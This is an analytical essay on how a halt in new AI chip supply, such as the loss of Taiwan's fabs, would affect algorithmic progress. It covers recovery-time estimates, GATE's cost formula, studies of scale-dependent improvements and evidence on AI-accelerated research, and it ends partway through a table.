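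Twenty months is about the time it takes to build one fab under normal conditions. It could be right for a company that already had a competitive process, trained staff and machines on order, and needed only more floor space. It looks far too short as an estimate of how soon rivals could match TSMC's technology. Samsung and Intel have spent many years and tens of billions of dollars trying. Wei, the head of TSMC, said in 2026 that the company's Korean competitor hoped to catch up within ten years and had set the same goal 20 years earlier. He called the plan "a pipe dream". He is not a neutral judge, but the ten-year target was the competitor's own.

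The specialists behind the 15-year estimate assumed a war or an embargo had made the whole Taiwanese chip industry unavailable, including its engineers and makers of specialised materials. They expected replacing it to cost trillions of dollars. One of them thought new fabs would take a few years even optimistically, and that without Taiwan's engineers the industry would end up at least a decade behind.

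Fifteen years is probably too long a forecast for AI chips. Taiwan makes roughly 60% of the world's semiconductors, so production could fall to the level of the early 2000s only if fabs in other countries also largely stopped. They might stop for a time because they depend on Taiwanese materials, but the makers of those materials would be easier to replace than TSMC. The estimate also predates TSMC's production in Arizona, which now uses some of the knowledge that the specialists expected to vanish. And it covers chips of all kinds, whereas AI needs only a fraction of the advanced ones and its buyers can pay more than almost anyone else.

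The two figures also describe different events. Neither applies to a blockade that leaves the fabs unharmed, because the same people would restart the same machines afterward. If an outage destroyed the fabs, AI chip output seems more likely to take five to ten years to regain its old level than either 20 months or 15 years, though there is little evidence for any figure. Even then, the compute stock might not return to its trend path, because the trend would have kept rising in the meantime.

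### The price of rapid expansion in GATE

The obvious way to speed up a recovery is to spend more. GATE includes a formula for how far that works. When companies try to expand the compute stock quickly, they run into shortages of tools, materials and skilled labour, and each extra chip costs more than the last. In GATE the total cost per year is

I = Q / (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × g)^χ − 1]

Here Q is the existing compute stock, H is the computing power a dollar buys when there are no shortages, and the expansion rate g is the compute added per year as a fraction of the existing stock. The timescale a measures how slowly suppliers adapt, and the exponent χ sets how steeply costs rise when buyers hurry them. GATE's defaults are two years for a and 4 for χ. With a two-year timescale, the stock can grow by about 50% a year before the extra costs become serious.

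Without any shortages, the same expansion would cost g × Q / H. Dividing the formula by that amount gives the factor by which haste raises the price:

| Compute added per year, as a share of the existing stock | Cost compared with the same expansion without shortages |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

Going from 100% to 200% a year doubles the compute added but raises the yearly cost almost eightfold. On these numbers, even very rich companies could not return to the old trend within a few months by spending more.

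However, the default values are only informed guesses. GATE's range is 3 to 5 for the exponent and one to four years for the timescale. Within those ranges, adding 100% a year could cost from 2.3 to about 156 times the price without shortages. Recent experience favours the low end. A stock that grows 2.6-fold in a year is adding compute at a rate of about 96% a year, even before replacing worn-out chips. At the default values, that would cost about nine times the normal price, but buyers of AI chips do not seem to have paid anything close to that much. This may be partly because suppliers saw the growth coming and had time to prepare.

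The formula also fits an outage poorly because it includes the compute stock but not the factories. After a blockade, the stock would be about as large as before and the fabs would still exist, so TSMC could return to its old output without building anything. GATE would still apply its full penalty for rapid growth. The penalty would be even larger if the new chips were twice as powerful, since it depends on added computing power, not added wafers. After a war that destroyed the fabs, GATE would instead underestimate the cost of new compute, keeping it at the prewar level as if TSMC could still make the chips.

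## Would algorithms keep improving if the supply of new chips stopped?

Algorithms would probably keep improving during a chip outage, but more and more slowly, because labs would lose the growth in experimental compute they have had for years. Nobody knows how well AI research would go without that growth, because every measurement of algorithmic progress comes from a period when computing power was rising fast.

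### How fast algorithms have improved

Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from threefold to 60-fold, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. The study covers only pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The figure therefore excludes what labs have gained since then by training models to reason through problems step by step.

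*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later estimated that algorithms improve sixfold a year. It placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale of capability, then used three families of Meta's Llama models to measure how much a model's score rises with extra compute when the algorithms stay the same. It attributed the remaining improvement to better algorithms. The estimate depends heavily on which family is used. The two older ones give fourfold and fivefold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

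In the same data, the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on the scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would still have added about 0.3 units a year if training compute had stayed fixed. So if no lab could train a larger model for a year, models might still make a little over half the usual progress. This assumes that researchers would keep finding improvements at the usual rate, which they might not do during an outage.

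The highest estimates of algorithmic progress measure catching up. Once one lab has reached a level of capability, others can usually match it with much less compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks, over time, the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each of several scores on a widely used index. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Results for individual scores range from twofold to 30,000-fold, and some of the trend lines are based on only two or three models.

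In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic blamed the high figures on two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which were easy to beat. Removing both still gave estimates of 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections stood, namely that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and that models that reason at length shift some of the computation from training to use, where the post's method does not count it.

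Catching up is faster than leading because followers know the goal is reachable and can copy the leaders, for example by training a small model on the output of a large one (distillation). A lab at the frontier has nobody to copy, so its progress in an outage would follow the slower rates. The faster rates suggest that smaller labs could close much of the gap while the leaders were short of chips.

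| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models at the frontier of capability | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess for all stages of training | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up to a level already reached | 16–60× | 2–200× (forecast for the next year) |

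The tenfold guess comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews these estimates and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". One of its criticisms is that the statistics often treat all labs' algorithms as equally good at any given time. If the labs with the best algorithms also use unusually large or small amounts of compute, the estimates can be far off in either direction.

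The review also gives reason to doubt that "algorithmic" is the right word. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, the later model should have been about a million times as efficient. Their designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. The review attributes much of the gain to better training data, and some to a few scale-dependent improvements that helped more as training runs grew.

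A more sceptical account, the 2026 post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, puts the gain from changes to the core learning method at less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. That excludes the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The author admits to having no experience of training such models, but checks the estimate against the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and a program called nanochat now produces a model of similar quality for $73. The author roughly guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a sixfold gain from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from software that makes fuller use of the chips, and eightfold from better data.

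Only the first of those gains would have required new chips. The other three multiply to 100-fold over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. An outage would not affect them equally. Human experts can write training material without AI chips, but much of the best new data comes from running large models, which would compete with experiments for the same machines. Software tuning is limited because no chip can be more than fully busy. Each new generation of chips normally gives engineers new inefficiencies to remove, but in an outage they would keep working on the old generation, where fewer and fewer remained.

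### Progress without larger training runs

Recent experience at the labs suggests that AI can advance without much more hardware. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, also used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*.

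These cases show that a lab can make large advances without much larger training runs, but not that it can do so without more compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has roughly tripled each year.

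Labs use most of their research compute for work other than the final training of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that only 9.6% of it paid for final training runs. The rest went to experiments, data generation, basic research and other development work. Two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, spent 12.3% and 22.6% on final runs. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual operations than of the spending, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

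A lab that uses a tenth of its research compute for final training runs could double the size of those runs by taking about a tenth of the compute it uses for everything else. Training compute could therefore keep growing for a while after an outage, even on a fixed stock of chips, but experimental compute could not because it already takes up most of the total.

Moving chips from serving customers to research would help only briefly. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If Anthropic cut off every customer, it would lose its revenue, and its research compute might rise by about half, which is what it would normally gain in three and a half months at a growth rate of fourfold a year. Renting chips from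 other companies could help more, but the leading labs would be bidding against one another.

### How much computing power a new algorithm takes

If inventing new algorithms takes little compute, a fixed stock of chips would hold researchers back very little. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, made the first systematic attempt to measure how much it takes. He listed 36 improvements to pre-training used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated from the original paper how many operations the experiments took and the computing capacity of the hardware they ran on.

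Many of the experiments were small. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, trained all its models on a single machine with eight graphics processors of a 2016 model. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no operations to develop, in several cases because they only rearranged a calculation without changing its result. Researchers could check those without training a whole model, though some needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Barnett also asked which improvements would still have been possible under a strict limit. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap at the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

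An outage would leave labs with far more than eight H100s. Barnett expects his results to overstate the effect of a compute cap, because researchers could respond by running their hardware for longer or designing experiments that need less compute. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in China. DeepSeek is a partial test of that claim. It had fewer chips than its American rivals but developed five of the 17 improvements that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3. However, it could build on work published by labs with more chips, and a worldwide outage would leave those labs short of chips too.

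The catalogue also counts only the experiments that appear in published papers, leaving out those that failed and most of the later work of checking that an improvement still helps in a big model. The accounts of OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax suggest that this missing work uses a lot of compute, because exploration and other research took at least three-quarters of their research compute. Barnett covers only the pre-training of open models, so he could not include the secret methods of the richest labs or the newer techniques for teaching models to reason.

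The experiments have also been getting bigger. Among improvements that took significant computation, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the capacity of the hardware used rose about 2.1-fold. If the trend continued to 2028, a typical improvement would need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s, a tiny fraction of the world stock of more than 15 million at the start of 2026. But a lab tests many ideas at once. If each test needs 2.1 times as much hardware every year and the lab's stock stays fixed, after two years it can run fewer than a quarter as many tests at a time.

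Whether that would happen depends on why experiments have grown. Perhaps the easy ideas are gone and the remaining ones show their value only in larger models, in which case an outage would slow research steadily. Or perhaps researchers ran bigger experiments simply because they had the chips, in which case they could go back to smaller ones and lose little. Barnett's data fit both explanations, since he studied a period in which compute was abundant.

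### What happens when experimental compute stops growing

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker give the first explanation a mathematical form in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They borrow a standard model of research from economics:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, but E now stands for experimental compute instead of effective compute. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises. The exponent λ sets how much it helps to add experimental compute, and β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. For example, if β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage improvement that the same experiments yield in a year.

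Experimental compute therefore has to keep growing for algorithms to keep improving at a steady percentage rate. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The three researchers cite an estimate of about 0.95 for that ratio at OpenAI, which would make the two growth rates almost equal.

One measure of AI capability is time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months. If it depends on effective compute, and if labs keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, its growth rate is proportional to that of research compute, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth. OpenAI's own forecast has its spending growth slowing from about 2028, which under this rule would delay AI that can do month-long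 tasks from 2029 to 2033.

Taken literally, the rule also predicts that progress would stop if compute stopped growing, which goes well beyond the evidence. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested their assumption about the effect of training compute by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and it held up fairly well. But that test did not cover how experimental compute turns into new algorithms, which matters most in an outage. Their model also assumes that software alone cannot drive an intelligence explosion.

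The rule also describes only the long run. Its authors ignore the period of adjustment because compute has been growing so fast that algorithmic progress would settle at its new pace within months. They add that this takes somewhat longer when compute slows down. In a complete freeze it takes much longer, and an outage might end before the adjustment is complete.

The same equation shows what would happen in the meantime. The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose that experimental compute stays constant from the first day of the outage, that A starts at 1, and that g is its growth rate on that day. The equation becomes

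dA/dt = g × A^(1−β)

and its solution is

A(t) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where t is the time in years. If algorithms were improving threefold a year before the outage, g is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

| Length of the freeze | No freeze | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7× | 1.6× | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| 1 year | 3× | 2.4× | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| 2 years | 9× | 4.4× | 3.2× | 2.3× |
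| 5 years | 243× | 14× | 6.5× | 3.5× |

The freeze would have little effect in the first six months. After two years, algorithms would be between 2.3 and 4.4 times as efficient as at the start, compared with nine times on the old trend. That is equivalent to between nine and 16 months of normal progress. The proportional rule predicts no progress, so it greatly overstates the effect of a short outage, but it is more accurate for a long one. With β at 1, algorithms would be improving by about 40% a year at the end of the second year and by less than 20% a year at the end of the fifth.

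Nobody has a good measurement of β. If the ratio λ/β is about 0.95, an estimate based on a single company's history, then β is slightly larger than λ. Economists usually take λ to be 1 or less, because doubling research resources tends to duplicate some work and so produce less than twice the results. A β between 0.5 and 1 would fit both the ratio and this assumption, which would make the middle columns of the table more plausible than the last one.

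A faster starting rate brings more progress during the outage but also a larger shortfall, because researchers use up the accessible ideas sooner. If algorithms had been improving sixfold a year, a two-year freeze with β at 1 would leave them 4.6 times as efficient, compared with 36 times without the freeze.

Experimental compute would also change somewhat. With β at 1, λ at 0.95 and the threefold starting rate, a lab that took chips from customers or rented them to raise its experimental compute by half on the first day would improve its algorithms 4.2-fold in two years, instead of 3.2-fold. If its chips instead wore out at 30% a year, the rate that GATE assumes, the improvement would be only 2.7-fold. Chips delivered just before the outage would help for a time, since a lab needs months to install them and turn the results of experiments into a trained model.

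More researchers could also make up for some of the missing chips. In an appendix, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker add human labour to their equation. They cite estimates that labour accounts for about two-thirds of the research input at OpenAI and that the company's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. With those numbers, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of capability by about 45% instead of 50%. Labour matters more under a complete freeze. If staff kept growing at that rate while experimental compute stood still, algorithms would keep improving by about 35% a year indefinitely.

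Algorithms may not keep improving as quickly during a long outage. The paper points out that companies hire researchers and buy chips out of the same investment, so the two could slow together. New researchers might also have little to do if they had to wait for computing time. On the other hand, labs would have money they could not spend on chips, and they would probably use some of it to hire people.

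## Would improvements found on a fixed stock of chips work at larger scale?

Most improvements found on a fixed stock of chips would probably work at larger scale, but their value could change a great deal. Some algorithmic improvements save the same share of compute in small and large training runs. A lab that found one during an outage would benefit at once and keep the benefit when new chips arrived. Others save a larger share in larger runs, so the lab would get part of their benefit only when it could train at larger scale. Still others help small models but do little for large ones.

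Researchers tell these cases apart by measuring how much an improvement raises algorithmic efficiency in training runs of several sizes.

### Why the largest gains needed large training runs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to work out which inventions made language models more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They started with a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and replaced one component at a time with an older version, a procedure called ablation. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, which is a measure of how badly it predicts the next word.

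Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain, and their gains overlapped. Undoing four refinements made since 2017 raised the compute needed 1.33-fold, compared with the 3.55-fold expected if their separate gains had multiplied. All the tested changes together, including the Transformer itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with an expected 21.7-fold. A lab that collected many small improvements during an outage might also gain less than it would expect from testing each one separately.

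An earlier study had estimated the total gain over the same period at 22,000-fold. To look for the missing part, Gundlach and colleagues trained models of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters in three designs: a modern Transformer, one resembling the 2017 original, and an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The two Transformers improved with scale at almost the same rate.

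The study also covers a change in how labs divide compute between larger models and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues advised putting most extra compute into larger models. In 2022 a DeepMind paper known as Chinchilla found that the amount of text should grow as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the choice makes little difference in runs of the size Kaplan had tested but matters increasingly in larger ones.

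They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable 2023 model, and reconstructed a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 and everything else 2.6. The first two depend on scale and make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms, which suit gains that multiply. In a run of 10¹⁶ operations, all these inventions together might give only a 20-fold gain.

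If this is right, some of what looks like steady invention is growth in compute. Transformers that kept the same design but had ever larger training runs would seem to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient when compared with ordinary Transformers. In an outage, this part of measured progress would stop as soon as training runs stopped growing, however many ideas researchers had, and would resume when the runs grew again.

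### How far the result applies to an outage

The 88% figure is extrapolated from very small models across about five orders of magnitude of compute, a step Epoch AI describes as heroic. If the measured difference between the LSTM and Transformer curves is off by a quarter, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Another version of the same check gives a range from 17-fold to over two million-fold. Few people have studied how best to scale up an LSTM, so better settings might also narrow its gap with the Transformer.

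The study covers only pre-training and includes no experiments on training data. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved in the year before its February 2026 review without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependence does not explain well.

An outage would also freeze compute at a far higher level than these experiments used, and for a limited time. The published curves allow a rough calculation that is not in the paper. Suppose a lab found a method that improved on today's Transformers as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, and that training compute, which normally grows fourfold a year, rose 16-fold after a two-year outage. The new method's advantage would then roughly triple. That is a substantial gain but far less than 352-fold, and labs might easily invent nothing that important during a two-year outage.

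More recent improvements may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat "mixture of experts", a design in which only a few of a model's many sub-networks process each word, as a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later papers that find much larger gains, sevenfold at 10²² operations in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. These estimates differ widely, but in both papers the gain grows with compute. Nobody has cleanly measured whether reinforcement learning, which teaches models to reason by rewarding correct answers, also works better at scale, but Forethought suspects it does, because a model must sometimes succeed before anyone can reward it.

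### Two formulas for what happens when compute stops growing

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare two simple formulas in an appendix. The conventional one is

C = A · T

A is still algorithmic efficiency, but C now stands for AI capabilities and T for training compute. The formula treats capabilities as proportional to effective compute, so better algorithms always help, even if T never changes. The alternative is a deliberately extreme case of scale-dependence:

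C = min(A, T) · T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms raise capabilities only until A reaches T. After that, capabilities stay at T² until compute increases.

In the following example, T stays at 4 while A doubles every year. The factories then reopen, and T doubles twice. For simplicity, A stops growing at that point.

| Moment | A | T | C = A · T | C = min(A, T) · T |
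|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the outage | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| After one year | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| After two years | 8 | 4 | 32 | 16 |
| After three years | 16 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| Compute doubles | 16 | 8 | 128 | 64 |
| Compute doubles again | 16 | 16 | 256 | 256 |

Under the conventional formula, capabilities double every year of the outage and double again each time compute doubles. Under the extreme formula, they stall after the first year, and each later doubling of compute quadruples them. Both formulas end at 256, but more of the growth comes during the rebound under the extreme formula.

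Cunningham and colleagues say that the work of Gundlach and colleagues shows "conclusively" that the conventional formula is wrong, but that is too strong for an extrapolation from such small models. The extreme formula is an illustration, and nobody has estimated where real algorithms would hit such a ceiling, if there is one. Gundlach's curves show an advantage that grows smoothly with compute, with no abrupt stop.

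Both formulas also take the growth of A as given, but researchers may overlook a scale-dependent improvement if they cannot test it in a large run. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested two methods meant to make attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each word to the others, more efficient. In a model of about 50 million parameters, both made training less efficient, and one roughly doubled the compute needed. In a model of about 110 million parameters, both left training efficiency within 7% of its level without them. Researchers who had tested the methods only on the smaller model would probably have dropped them.

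If researchers missed scale-dependent improvements during an outage, labs would have fewer finished algorithms ready when the chips came back, though researchers might find the missing ones soon afterwards. Forethought argues that larger runs make these improvements easier to notice, since even a clumsy version can beat a well-tuned older method by a wide margin. A late discovery would also have a greater immediate effect than the same discovery made earlier with less compute. Part of the gain would then come some months after the new chips arrived, once labs had used them for experiments.

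### Would researchers turn to methods for smaller runs?

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing and had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed amount of compute. Under a long shortage, they might instead develop algorithms that make better and better use of small runs, as some academic labs already do. Barnett likewise thinks scarcity could shift research towards methods that suit smaller training runs.

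Such a shift would mean more progress during the outage and fewer improvements that could be used only after it ended. The size of the shift would depend on how long labs expected the shortage to last. A lab that expected Taiwan's factories to reopen within a year would have good reason to keep preparing for larger runs. If a war had destroyed the factories, methods for a fixed stock of chips would be much more attractive.

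DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model under American export controls, again provides a partial test. DeepSeek (2024) reported that the full training took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million hours on the better H100 and, according to Sanderson and colleagues, performed about as well as V3 or worse. DeepSeek's figure excludes its earlier research and experiments.

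DeepSeek, however, saved compute while still training a large model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Its developers used a mixture-of-experts design, a form of attention that needs less memory, and lower-precision arithmetic. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an Epoch AI essay, Josephson (2025) notes that the most important of these methods work best at scale. Scarcity pushed DeepSeek to reduce the compute that large runs needed, and such methods would carry over well to a larger stock of chips. But DeepSeek is only one company, and the export controls restricted its chip supply without freezing it, so it could still expect to train larger models later.

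Josephson, who worked on the study with Sanderson, estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain from algorithms. He concludes that hardware limits would slow progress without stopping it. The essay also includes an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that labs can extrapolate from small experiments. Davidson points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few experiments are as large as the biggest training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects.

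That reply is fairly reassuring about an outage, because labs could still run experiments of that size. They would have trouble with methods whose value appears only in runs larger than any they could carry out.

### Improvements that fade or fail in larger models

Some gains shrink with scale. Sanderson and colleagues also tested three methods that they classed as compute-independent, which together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold in the smaller model but only 1.8-fold in the one roughly twice its size. Josephson's essay cites only the higher figure. The tests stopped long before the models had finished learning, so the measured decline may not be exact, but it is a reason not to assume that a gain will stay constant.

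Gains from new optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training, can also shrink at larger scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and found that many reported gains over the standard one, AdamW, came from giving AdamW poor settings. The best alternatives saved less compute as models grew, and at 1.2 billion parameters AdamW needed only 1.1 times as much compute as they did. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the ranking of optimizers changed with model size. One group that could beat AdamW in small models lost that advantage in a model of 720 million parameters, while two others pulled well ahead.

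Better data might transfer poorly as well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. With compute fixed at 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both together produced progress of about 1.57-fold a year on fixed compute, well below the usual estimate of threefold.

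Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models most. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one can learn from almost any useful text. Strict selection can even harm a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model must be trained on it dozens of times. If Patel and Han are right, a lab that perfected its data on small models during an outage might have to select it again for larger ones.

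Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Labs therefore test new methods in stages. DeepSeek tested two new methods on models with 15.7 billion and 228.7 billion parameters before using them in DeepSeek-V3. One of them, which trains the model to predict several words ahead, improved most test scores at both sizes. But on a broad multiple-choice exam, it raised the smaller model's score by 3.3 points and lowered the larger model's by about one point.

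DeepSeek's larger tests used about a fiftieth as much compute as its final run. After a two-year outage, a lab might want to train a model with 16 times the compute of its largest so far. A test at a fiftieth of that size would take about a third as much compute as the lab's largest previous run. The lab could therefore run such tests on its old chips before new ones arrived, but each would take so much compute that the lab could check only a few methods.

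Other failures would appear only at larger scale. Patel and Han list several that become more likely as models and clusters grow: the corrections a model receives in training can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and the links between chips can become too slow. They argue that much of the work on model design has gone into removing such obstacles. Nobody would run into the next obstacles during an outage, so they would still be unfixed when the chip supply recovered.

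DeepSeek's main training run took less than two months, so a failed run and a second attempt might delay a lab by a few months. Because rivals would be getting new chips at the same time, many labs might train their first larger models with methods they already trusted and save the untested ones for the next run.

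## Could AI-run research make up for the missing chips?

AI-run research could make up for some of the missing chips in an outage, but nobody has shown that it could make up for all of them. A lab can add AI researchers without hiring, by running more copies of a program. If better algorithms halve the computing power each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Research labour could therefore grow quickly even while no new chips arrived.

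*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model of this process that separates more efficient AI from more capable AI. More efficient AI does more research per unit of compute, while more capable AI takes over tasks that only people could do before. Both matter, because research combines many kinds of work and the slowest kind holds back the rest. By design, the model omits the limit on compute for experiments, which an outage would tighten.

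AI systems that do research also need chips to run. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 OpenAI announcement that the share of the company's research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. In an outage, chips used to run AI researchers would be unavailable for experiments.

### How much AI already speeds up research

The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval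 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate depends heavily on how it is made. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier near-doubling in the rate of progress to April 2024, around when labs turned to reasoning models. However, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent acceleration.

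If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased research labour by much more than that. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding those algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and experimental compute grows no faster either, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the real increase may now be about tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

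METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. This is weak evidence about what would happen in an outage, because Anthropic was adding chips rapidly throughout the period. METR's analysis of bottlenecks would be the most useful part for this question, but Anthropic redacted it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

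Another METR study did hold the hardware fixed. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. According to METR (2026), the contest resembles real pre-training research, and large commercial models have adopted at least one method from it, the Muon optimizer. METR started six AI models from a highly tuned record and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. It then estimated how much each model could spend before further gains cost more than they would from human researchers. The estimates ranged from zero to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

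The agents thus ran into diminishing returns quickly, at least on a problem that people had already worked on extensively. Labs now have considerably stronger models than the best two in the test, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. A shortage would also change the comparison with people, because compute would cost more and make the agents more expensive. But labs would also have more money left for whatever research they could still do.

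### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if it cannot. Economists often describe the difference with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In AI research, Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experimental compute, L is research labour by people and AI, and α is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ determines how well compute and labour can replace each other. They are substitutes if ρ is above zero and complements if it is below zero. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which Cotra assumes with equal weights.

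When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and Y approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ) × K. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example with α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, which puts the ceiling at 0.5^(−5), or 32, times K. Forethought rounds this to 30. In that case, without more chips, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could make algorithms improve only about 30 times as fast as today.

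The formula also shows how quickly the pace would approach the ceiling. Here today's pace, labour and compute all equal 1, and compute does not change:

| Research labour | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
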